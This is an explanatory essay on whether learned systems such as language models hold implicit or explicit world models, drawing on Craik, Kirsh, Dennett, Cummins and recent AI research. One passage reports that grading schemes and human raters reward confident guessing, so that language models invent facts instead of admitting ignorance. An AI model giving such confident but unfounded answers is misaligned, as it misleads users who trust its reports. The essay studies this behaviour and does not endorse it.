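# Implicit and explicit world models in learned systems, and what the difference means for reasoning

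## World models and lists of facts

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal representation of some part of the world. It represents the state of that part, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and in the fuller sense it also represents how the state changes. A chess program has a world model because it tracks the board and applies the rules for moving pieces. A system can also give good answers without a world model, by storing many separate facts or following shortcuts that happen to work. The two kinds of system are hard to tell apart on familiar questions, but they should fail in different situations. This is why it matters that researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, owe their abilities to world models or to stored facts and shortcuts.

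The idea of a world model goes back at least to *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world in its head can try out several actions in the model, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise. Craik split reasoning into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. An engineer designing a bridge reasons this way, and so doesn't have to build one and send a train over it to see whether it holds.

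Craik thought machines could do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide. It is a model, on Craik's definition, because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter. Craik also expected every such model to break down somewhere, because it is not the same thing as what it models.

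### Learned systems

Unlike the tide predictor, which people designed part by part, a modern AI system gets its abilities from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the standard outline. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and hold whatever the network has retained. Activations are the numbers that the units pass along while the network processes an input, so they change from input to input.

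Developers first train most language models to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people judged better.

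Next-token prediction does not explicitly require a world model. But as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may lead a network to represent those things internally. It may also lead the network to memorise a lot of text. It is difficult to tell which happened from performance on the training distribution, the range of inputs from which the training examples came. The difference ought to show on "out of distribution" inputs, which are of a kind that was rare or absent in that range.

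A change from one state to the next is a transition. Zhu writes it as

s<sub>t+1</sub> ~ p( · | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, e),

which means that the present state s<sub>t</sub>, the action a<sub>t</sub> and the environment e together fix the probabilities of each possible next state. Zhu's own definition of a world model is loose. It takes in any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, so a plain map qualifies as well as a simulator.

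### One town, stored two ways

Take a town with nine intersections in three rows and three columns, joined by 12 two-way streets.

```
A1 --- A2 --- A3
 |      |      |
B1 --- B2 --- B3
 |      |      |
C1 --- C2 --- C3
```

The state is the traveller's position and which streets are open, and a transition is a move of one block. One visitor carries a list of routes with an entry for every ordered pair of places. Nine starting points times eight destinations makes 72 entries, and the entry for B1 to A3 is "B2, B3, A3". Another visitor carries a map that shows the 12 streets but no routes, so this visitor also needs a method for finding them. A simple one is to mark every intersection one block from the start, then every unmarked intersection one block from those, and so on until the destination is marked, and then to trace the path back.

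On an ordinary day, both visitors find a shortest route for each of the 72 journeys. An examiner who asked only about ordinary days could not tell which visitor had the map. The visitor with the list would probably answer faster.

Suppose the street between B2 and B3 is closed, and every route on the list goes east or west first and then north or south. Twelve of the 72 entries use the closed street, and the other 60 still work. The visitor with the list has only one route from B2 to B3, and it is blocked. The visitor with the map crosses out the street and searches again. A2, B1 and C2 are one block from B2; A1, A3, C1 and C3 are two blocks away; and B3 is now three blocks away, through A2 and A3. The same method finds new routes for the other eleven journeys. Of the twelve new routes, eight are no longer than the originals and four are two blocks longer.

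The list could cover street closures in advance, but it would need 294,912 entries, because 12 streets that may each be open or closed give 4,096 versions of the town, and each version needs 72 entries. Even without closures, the list grows much faster than the number of streets. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 streets but 9,900 ordered pairs of places, each of which needs its own entry.

The map is better because each street appears on it once, as a separate item, not because it is shorter. When one street in the town changes, only one place on the map has to change, and the search then finds new routes for every journey affected. A short rule can lack this advantage. The instruction "go along your row to the right column, then along the column to the right row" is a heuristic, a shortcut that works in familiar cases without representing the state. It takes one sentence and gets all 72 journeys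 right in the open town, but when the street closes it fails on exactly the same 12 as the list.

There are two complications. First, the list in a sense contains the map, because 24 of its entries are one-block journeys from which a visitor could draw all 12 streets. Looking up routes doesn't use that information, and separate tests are needed to show whether a system uses what it contains. Second, maps can be wrong. A visitor whose map shows a street that was never built will do worse on an ordinary day than one with an accurate list.

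Learned systems have failed in ways similar to the closed street example. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It tended to label photographs with rulers in them as malignant, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in its training data. Another network learned to play the video game Breakout, apparently with great skill, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. That change would hardly matter to a player who thinks in terms of paddles and balls.

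Some models fall between a list and a full simulation. Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, that orders models by the questions they help a user answer. A look-up table, at the bottom, covers only the questions stored in it. A chart of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a model of the planets with moving parts, also shows where they will be relative to one another later on. A gravitational simulator is needed to work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. So it helps to ask which questions a model can be used to answer. The street map, for example, can be used to find a way around a closed road, but not to estimate how long a journey takes at rush hour.

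### Having a model, and having it in readable form

The town example raises the question of whether a system has a world model or only stored facts and heuristics. Whether its contents are explicit or implicit is a separate question. Here, an explicit world model is one that a person can locate, read and run on its own, such as a program or a written set of rules. An implicit world model exists only in the weights and activations of a system that has no separate part for it. Stored facts and heuristics can also be explicit or implicit, and systems of all four kinds exist. People often confuse the two questions by treating "implicit" as a polite way of saying that there is no model, or by mistaking a large body of readable facts for a model.

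| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **World model** | A physics simulator (in the town: the street map with its search method) | A network with an internal map |
| **Only stored facts and heuristics** | An encyclopedia (in the town: the route list) | A network with memorised associations |

An engineer can open a physics simulator, find the line that sets the strength of gravity, change it and run the program again. An encyclopedia is just as readable, but it can't be run. Even if it states the law of gravitation, the reader has to do the calculations.

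*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates a network with an internal map using a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The network takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. In between, it computes the robot's place in a simplified floor plan of the room, which is enough to determine how the robot moves. No file in the machine contains the floor plan. A second vacuum cleaner might instead have learned to associate particular camera images with particular turns. Both networks look like long lists of numbers to someone inspecting them, which is why most of the dispute concerns the right-hand column of the table.

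AI research began with explicit world models. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a hand-built world of blocks to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-built models did not work in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could form internal approximations of their surroundings through training. Nobody wrote those approximations down, however, and experts now disagree about whether they exist. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that predicts text accurately is learning a world model, because text is a projection of the world. Mitchell quotes this claim and asks for the evidence. The Quanta article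 concludes that language models appear to learn "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another.

### Manheim's fragments, and a reply

David Manheim took a position between those two in *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* (2023). He reasoned that language models must contain implicit models of the many subjects on which they give meaningful answers, and that these are, in a relevant sense, equivalent to the models people use. But he thought the systems lacked coherence, which includes knowing which model to use when. He tied this position to several failures that users could see, and argued that they were related. Language models invented citations, contradicted themselves, confused fact with fiction, and did badly in situations unlike their training data.

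Manheim gives the example of a physics exam question that lists an object's mass, volume, temperature, velocity and position, and asks how much energy it will transfer to the ground on impact. A student who understands the subject recognises a ballistics problem and ignores the temperature, while a weaker student looks for an equation that contains the listed variables. Language models also switch between world models, but Manheim compared them to improvising actors, who take up whatever part the conversation suggests. A system that can discuss the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books, probably has no clear boundary between its models of fantasy and of reality. In his view, a single correct answer would not show whether a system understands the subject. GPT-2, an early language model, gave Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with a probability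 of 83.4%, but a child who had memorised the fact for a test could also name him without knowing what evolution is.

A commenter, a physicist, was unconvinced. In Manheim's screenshots, GPT-3.5 had answered the bludger question with phrases like "in the Harry Potter universe", which suggests that it did distinguish fiction from reality. The commenter attributed the false answers to RLHF. Trainers reward a model for "giving it a shot", because a model rewarded for "I don't know" would say so every time, and human raters sometimes prefer untrue answers. Manheim replied that the implicit models are real but amount to "a bunch of fragments", and agreed that this does not explain everything.

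Later work gives the commenter a good deal of support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that next-token training produces some falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays after pre-training. Post-training should then teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages this, since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*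 (2026) cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. If a model has such a signal and still answers confidently, bad incentives are a more natural explanation than a missing world model. Kalai and colleagues note, though, that RLHF has also reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions.

I would not count invented birthdays against Manheim, or for him.

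No world model, however good, would let anyone work out a stranger's date of birth, so a system must have that fact stored. Other errors are closer to his point. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning letter by letter, counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to a poor model, in the statistical sense, and incentives to guess do little to explain them.

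Self-contradiction is better evidence that a system's knowledge is in fragments than invented facts are. A reward for guessing explains why a system answers when it lacks the relevant facts, but it explains much less well why a system that has those facts would give two answers that cannot both be true. Finding such contradictions requires questions whose answers depend on one another, as the 72 journeys in the town all depend on the same 12 streets.

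## What "explicit" and "implicit" mean

People who agree about how a neural network works could still disagree about whether its internal map of a city is explicit, because they mean different things by the word. An engineer might say the map isn't explicit, because no separate part of the network predicts what happens next. Someone who cares how easily an outsider can read the map might say it is. A psychologist would ask whether the network can describe the map. A philosopher who follows Daniel Dennett would ask whether the network stores the map, stores facts that imply it, or only acts as if it had one.

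### A separate part of the system

The engineer's meaning is common in recent writing on robots and planning. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) calls a world model explicit if it has a standalone function for the environment's dynamics, which takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state. Running the function repeatedly on its own predictions produces a rollout, a sequence of imagined future states. An implicit world model captures regularities that help with prediction but has no standalone dynamics function. In *A Step Toward World Models*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for robotics, listing "implicit modeling" separately from designs that generate video or predict a compressed internal state.

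A separate dynamics function is useful in practice because an engineer can keep it when giving the system a new goal. A system that has learned only which action to take for one goal may have to start learning again. But the boundary between explicit and implicit models is blurry. Zhu describes "world-action models", which learn to predict future observations and to choose actions together, and adds that even a plain policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a model. If "implicit" is used that broadly, almost any competent agent has an implicit world model, and the term is not very informative.

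This meaning also concerns how a system is laid out, not whether anyone can understand it. A learned dynamics function is usually itself a neural network, so an engineer can run it and look at its predictions but can't read its rules the way they could read those of a hand-written simulator.

### How much work it takes to read

On an older view, a system represents something explicitly if a distinct physical unit encodes it by its form, as a written word does. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) attributes this view to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. The view fits neural networks badly because one set of connection weights can store many things at once, so there may be no distinct unit for any one of them.

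Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is more explicit the less computation a reader needs to extract it. The numeral "5" represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125", which the reader has to calculate. In the strict form of Kirsh's test, information counts as explicit if the reader can recover it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the representation.

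On Kirsh's test, the binary numeral 1110, which stands for fourteen, explicitly represents the fact that fourteen is even. A binary number is even whenever its last digit is 0, and checking one digit takes one step however long the numeral is. In base three, fourteen is 112, and the last digit is no longer enough to tell whether the number is even. Every power of three is odd, so the number is even only if the numeral contains an even number of 1s, and the reader has to go through all the digits. Base three does make it easy to see whether a number is divisible by three, which takes more work in binary. Both numerals identify the number exactly, but they make different facts about it easy to read.

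Explicitness in this sense is a matter of degree, and it also depends on the reader. Most people would need a calculator to find the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125, but someone who had memorised the powers of five would know that it is 5. *Explicitness with psychological ground* accepts that explicitness comes in degrees but keeps a requirement about structure in addition to ease of reading.

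### What the system can state

Psychologists usually call knowledge explicit if a person can report it. Arthur Reber, for example, showed people strings of letters such as "aaba", some random and some following an artificial grammar, and then asked them to classify new strings. People who classified them consistently but could not state the grammar's rules counted as having implicit knowledge of those rules.

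Grammar outside the laboratory works the same way. A fluent speaker of English notices at once that "the dogs is asleep" is wrong. But a speaker who never studied grammar may have no concept of a subject or a verb, and so can't state the rule or recognise it when someone else does. A linguist may be able to write out the rules of a foreign language but unable to hold a conversation in it. Linguists check a written rule by asking fluent speakers whether particular sentences sound right, and they change the rule if the speakers' answers contradict it. So even someone who speaks a language and can state its grammar may be wrong about the rules they follow when they speak. Language models can also state a rule and then break it.

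Being able to state something is different from having it in an easily readable form. Steiner points out that the visual system processes a great deal of information that never becomes conscious, and argues that the brain may represent such information explicitly even though the person can't report it. Information stated in words can also be hard to extract. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence about officers who are policed by officers, but few people can understand it without effort.

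### Dennett's three kinds

Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation" divides representations into explicit, implicit and tacit. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes an explicit representation as one that a system physically stores and can interpret and use. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. A tacit representation is built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator that adds with circuits stores neither the answer to 2 + 2 nor the rules of arithmetic, but its engineers designed the circuits to follow those rules. A calculator that looked up its answers in a table would have explicit entries.

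The town with nine intersections illustrates all three. The visitor's map explicitly represents the 12 streets and implicitly represents the 72 routes. If the visitor searches the map out of habit, without consulting instructions, the search method is tacit. The other visitor's list explicitly represents the routes and implicitly represents the streets, since its one-block entries imply them.

In Dennett's sense, a network has an implicit world model if the model follows logically from sentences the network has stored. Machine-learning researchers who use the term mean that the network's weights and activations function as a world model, which is often closer to what Dennett called tacit. Dennett's definition also ignores how much computation it takes to recover the implicit information, which matters to Kirsh. For example, the product of two large primes implies both primes, but finding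 them may take an enormous amount of computation.

The table applies the four meanings to some awkward cases.

| What the system has | A separate part? | Cheap to read? | Can the system state it? | Dennett's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evenness of fourteen, in the numeral 1110 | No | Yes | No | Implicit |
| A fluent speaker's grammar | Disputed | No | Often not | Tacit |
| A linguist's written grammar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explicit |
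| A chess program's habit of moving its queen early | No | No | No | Tacit |
| A map that a simple function can read from a network's activations | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Explicit |
| A learned simulator in its own module | Yes | Its predictions, but not its rules | Not necessarily | Explicit predictions, tacit rules |

The speaker's grammar is "disputed" in the first column because Noam Chomsky thought it belongs to a separate subsystem of the mind, which consciousness can't inspect. If he was right, a part of the mind can be separate even if its owner can't describe it.

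### The chess program and its queen

The chess case comes from a conversation Dennett had with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program was equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked where that information could be.

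The goal might appear only while the program runs. Suppose the code has a general rule for bringing out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and those circumstances usually arise in the opening. The program will then construct the goal of moving its queen, although no programmer wrote it down. Cummins found this version boring, because someone who looked at the running program's memory would find the goal there.

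The habit could also come from the order in which the program considers moves. Cummins imagined a program that examines moves by its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, because the designer was thinking of later stages of the game, few opening moves will score well and the program will reach the queen too soon. The program may also have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights, so that the habit is partly caused by the opponents' play. Cummins compared this with directions to his house that list only turns and landmarks. They get a driver there, but nobody can work out where the house is without following them, on the road or on a map.

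These explanations fit the same games but predict different play in others. Against a weak opponent who left the centre alone, the program with poor tactics might keep its queen at home, while the program with misjudged scoring would probably still bring it out. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" is a good summary of the familiar games, but it isn't enough to predict which of these would happen.

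Cummins also considered a version whose code contains an instruction to move the queen early. He denied that even this program believes it should do so. The program executes the rule, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, but can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or revise it in light of evidence. The program does represent the position of the pieces, because it stores and consults that position.

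Spitzer is more willing to call built-in know-how a representation. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, Spitzer requires that a representation carry information and have the function of carrying it. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have that function, while the calculator's circuits do because engineers gave it to them. The function condition reasonably excludes the rubber band. But meeting both conditions doesn't enable the calculator to reason about arithmetic, which was Cummins's main concern. On either account, a system can represent a state and merely execute the rules that change it. A neural network could likewise represent the state in its activations and carry the transition rules in its weights.

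### A map inside a network

Suppose researchers can read a network's position on a map from its activations with a linear probe, a function that computes a weighted sum. An engineer who wanted a separate dynamics function would call the map implicit. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that it would be explicit in Dennett's sense if a particular direction in the network's activations stands for a particular feature of the world. The map would also pass Kirsh's test, at least for the researchers, because a weighted sum is easy to compute. The probe doesn't show whether the rest of the network reads the map in the same way.

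Smith warns against expecting everything a network can do to take this form. The chess program AlphaZero chooses its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of the combined results of a long search, its choice may be easy to find in the system, but the reason for it may not be stored anywhere. This can be true even though the search generates positions using explicit rules of chess.

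### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll gave the classic argument that an engineer could not get rid of implicit knowledge by writing everything down, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction with the same title, report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

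The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion:

(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them, so Achilles asks it to grant a further premise:

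(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise now has three premises, and can ask why anyone who accepts all three must accept Z. Achilles needs another premise:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D too, then asks for E, the statement that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million remaining.

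Achilles needs the Tortoise to draw the conclusion, but each line he adds only gives the Tortoise another premise to accept. Similarly, Cummins notes that a rule in a computer's memory has no effect until the program passes control to it. According to Steiner, this is why even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought that the mind works on explicit symbols, accepted that some rules must be hard-wired. So every explicit world model depends on some implicit competence. The town map needs a visitor who can search it, and a physics simulator needs a processor that executes its code.

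But the regress does not show how much implicit competence a system needs, and it may need very little. Standard versions of propositional logic have a single rule of inference, which goes from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", and everything else can be a written axiom. A Tortoise that followed this rule could have reached Z soon after accepting C. Similarly, a processor with a small, fixed set of instructions can run both a chess program and a weather model, because everything specific to chess or the weather is in the code.

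This is why the regress doesn't make the distinction between explicit and implicit models pointless. People can inspect an explicit model, change one part of it and use it for new purposes, even though something else has to apply it. Cummins gives the example of a system for repairing appliances, which might have the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" or the belief "if the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start". The rule is faster because the system doesn't have to work out what to do, but the belief is useful in more situations. Someone who wants to change the blade of an electric saw safely can infer from the belief, but not from the rule, that the saw should be unplugged. The belief can also be false, for instance if the saw has a battery, and a system that stores it as a belief can correct it.

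People being able to inspect a model is a separate benefit from the system being able to use it. A programmer can open a chess program's file and delete an instruction about the queen, but the program itself can't access that file. Cummins describes the file as a database for the interpreter, the software that runs the program, not for the program itself. People can sometimes alter an implicit model too, but they have to find it first.

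### The two words from here on

From here on, this report uses "explicit" and "implicit" in the engineer's sense when describing world models. A learned simulator in a separate module is explicit if a person can read the states it predicts, even if its internal rules are as hard to read as any other network's. A map inside a network that has no separate part for it is implicit, even though a probe may read it easily and Dennett's definition might make it explicit. "Readable" describes information that a simple operation can recover, and "stated" describes what a system puts into words. For Dennett's other two kinds, this report uses "implied" for what follows from stored information and "tacit" for know-how that a system acts on without storing it as a rule.

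## When a system uses a model and when it only contains true information

A probe might find an accurate map in a network even though erasing the map would not change the network's behavior. Such a network contains true information about the world but does not use it. Philosophers face a similar problem with brains. Many of them, including William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea, roughly agree that an internal structure represents something in the world if the two correspond and the system uses the correspondence to succeed at a task. Williams (2025) applies this view to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

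A system uses a world model operationally when it meets both conditions:

1. Correspondence. Some internal states pair up with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. In symbols, if f pairs each internal state x with a thing f(x), then R(x, y) holds inside the system exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds in the world. Real matches are usually approximate.
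2. Exploitation. The system's processing depends on R, and its success at the task depends on how closely R matches S.

R and S can be different kinds of relation. A rat's brain contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots are strongly connected and tend to fire together, so the strength of a connection corresponds to closeness in space. In several proposed models of route planning, the place cells run "offline", and the brain uses their connections to find the shortest route to a goal. If the connections matched the surroundings badly, the rat would choose bad routes.

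The definition also suggests an experiment. If researchers change the internal map, the system's answers should change to those that would be right in a world that matched the new map. Worse answers alone wouldn't show that the system uses the map, because damage to almost any working part would cause them.

### Almost anything corresponds to something

The correspondence condition is too easy to meet. If we name nine pebbles after the town's nine intersections, and call two pebbles "linked" when a street joins the intersections they are named after, the pebbles correspond perfectly to the town. This is true for any of the 362,880 ways of assigning the names.

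This is why hardly any philosophers think correspondence is enough. Nothing responds to the links between the pebbles, so they fail the exploitation condition. Shea's example is the colour of neurons. Slight differences in hue between a person's neurons might mirror some relation in their surroundings, but no process in the brain takes hue as an input. Williams gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to be separated by distances that match those between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may respond to the distances between these patterns, but the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches flies.

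It also helps to say in advance which structure a system is supposed to model. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) fix the level of description before they ask what a world model can explain. They argue that someone who could change the level afterwards could redescribe anything as a world model, so no result would count against the idea.

Language models raise a harder problem, because text about the world has its own structure. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in language models. The match was weak, and *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) puts the correlation at roughly 0.2. But people also use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar sentences. The models may be using the match between their activations and word statistics, which would make the match with the colours a side effect.

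A test using capital cities could separate the two explanations. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Williams proposes adjusting a network's activations to fit either the real capitals or writers' habits more closely, and seeing which adjustment helps the network more.

In work that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular set of numbers to their activations. The addition changed a model's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers to the activations for other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu", although the addition had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the models' answers depend on a relation between activations, but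 that relation could mirror either the world or the text.

Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the cities' true latitudes and longitudes. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the right country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. The evidence that the models use this information would be stronger if moving the activation for Tokyo to the coordinates of Paris had made a model answer "France".

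### Success at what?

The exploitation condition refers to a task, and people can describe the same behaviour as different tasks. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This completion is now wrong as an answer about Poland but still right as a prediction of what people write.

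Someone might reply that a text-only system can only have tasks about text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020, using the story of a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates an islander. Since it has no experience of coconuts, it is hard to see how it could mean anything by the signal for "coconut".

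Williams identifies a system's task by looking at its history. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually food, so the frog's task is to catch food. Similarly, a language model's task depends on what its training reinforced. Pre-training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, but human raters look for honest and helpful answers, so Williams concludes that models trained on their feedback have tasks that include being right about the world.

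This probably overstates how well human feedback tracks truth. A rater who had not heard about Kraków would also have rewarded "Warsaw", so the training favours what raters believe. But a model can use a map of the world even when its task doesn't reward truth. For instance, to predict text by a person who is bad at geography, a model might start from the correct capitals and then introduce mistakes. To predict a model's behaviour, it is enough to identify a task and the internal structure that explains the model's success at it.

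### Coins in a pocket

True information about the world can explain a system's success on familiar cases but may not help it with new ones. A distinction in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) helps explain why.

Suppose every coin in someone's pocket is silver. "All the coins in this pocket are silver" is then true, and so is "all copper conducts electricity". A wooden spoon would have conducted electricity if it had been made of copper, but a copper penny would not have been silver if it had been in the pocket. Goodman called generalisations like the copper one "lawlike" and those like the pocket one "accidental". A lawlike generalisation supports answers to "what if" questions. It also supports learning from samples, since one piece of copper that conducts is a reason to expect the next to conduct, while nine silver coins give little reason to expect the tenth to be silver.

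Whether a sentence is lawlike depends on how the regularity it describes came about, not on its wording. If the owner of the pocket collects silver coins and throws all others away, there is a reason the coins are silver, so the tenth coin will probably be silver too.

Facts that "happen to be true" are like the coins. The link between rulers and malignant skin lesions was one such fact, since putting a ruler next to a mole does not make it malignant. A system that relies on this kind of regularity will do well until someone asks it about a case where the regularity has no reason to hold.

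### Idle truths and useful falsehoods

A person may know that a shop closes on Mondays, walk there on a Monday, and remember only at the locked door. They had stored a true fact but didn't use it. The philosophers Piccinini and Hetherington define knowledge so that knowing a fact includes knowing how to use a representation of it to guide action when needed. On their account, the shopper had this ability but failed to exercise it. A fact stored where it could never guide action would not count as known.

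False models can also be useful. In the second century, Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had each planet move around a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. Astronomers used this system for about 1,400 years because it predicted the planets' positions in the sky fairly well. On the blog Still Water, a former student of the historian Owen Gingerich recalls being told that Copernicus's Sun-centred model met resistance partly because it fitted the facts less well.

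Ptolemy's system worked because it got an important relation right. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and the arrow from the Sun to Mars. Ptolemy's small circle for Mars corresponds to the Earth–Sun arrow, and the large circle corresponds to the Sun–Mars arrow. Adding them in either order gives the same direction in the sky. So by the two conditions, astronomers did use a model of the planets' directions.

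Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicts its direction quite well but gets its distance wrong. In the model, the Moon is almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. It should then sometimes look almost twice as wide, and anyone can see that it doesn't.

### Two lookup tables and a student

Li and colleagues point out that a programmer could predict every board in noughts and crosses with a table that lists each sequence of moves next to the position it produces. The table would have 549,946 entries, including unfinished games and the empty board, and it would never be wrong. They think it would be unhelpful to say that a program that used this table had a model of the game.

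A lookup table for noughts and crosses can contain only true information without being a model of the game. The game has only 5,478 distinct positions, and many appear in the table more than once because different orders of moves lead to them. If X takes the centre, O the top left corner and X the bottom right, the board looks the same as if X had taken the bottom right first and the centre later. The table stores these as unrelated entries, so changing one doesn't change the other. It also has no entry for what happens if someone rubs out the X in the centre, because no legal game reaches a board with one X, one O and O to move.

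A table that instead gave the next position for each position and move would be a world model, though a crude one that worked only for the usual rules. It would have one item for each state of the board, everything that could follow would depend on that item, and a player could use the table to play out whole games in advance.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought that this machine would talk like an intelligent person but be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. The machine also fails the test for operational use. If the judge tells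 a story about a locked door, no part of the machine stands for the door, so an engineer has nothing to change that would make all the later replies treat it as open.

Block's machine shows that good conversation doesn't logically require a world model, but it shows less about machines that anyone could build. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>300</sup> strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10<sup>100</sup> made sense, there would be 10<sup>200</sup> to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real system has to save space by exploiting regularities. Some of these might be regularities of the world, but others are regularities of language, such as grammar and stock phrases.

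The weaker student in Manheim's physics example, who looks for an equation that contains the listed variables, is a more realistic case. Suppose the student is asked for the kinetic energy with which an object will hit the ground. The object has a mass of 2 kilograms and is moving at 3 metres per second, 10 metres up. The student sees a mass and a velocity, remembers that kinetic energy is ½mv², and answers 9 joules. The right answer, ignoring air resistance, is 205 joules, because the object gains another 196 as it falls.

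The student's equation is true, and it is as lawlike as the generalisation about copper. The student's mistake is choosing it based on the letters in the question rather than on what the object is about to do. This student would get full marks on exercises that list only a mass and a velocity. So a system can store a real law of nature and still use it as a heuristic.

### From a map to a simulator

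Some models can answer more "what if" questions than others. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) compares models of the solar system by how many of these questions they can answer.

| Model of the solar system | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question stored in it | Any other question |
| Static map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
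| Orrery | When will the next eclipse be? | What if Mars had a larger orbit? |
| Gravitational simulator | What if Mars had a larger orbit? | Anything that its physics leaves out |

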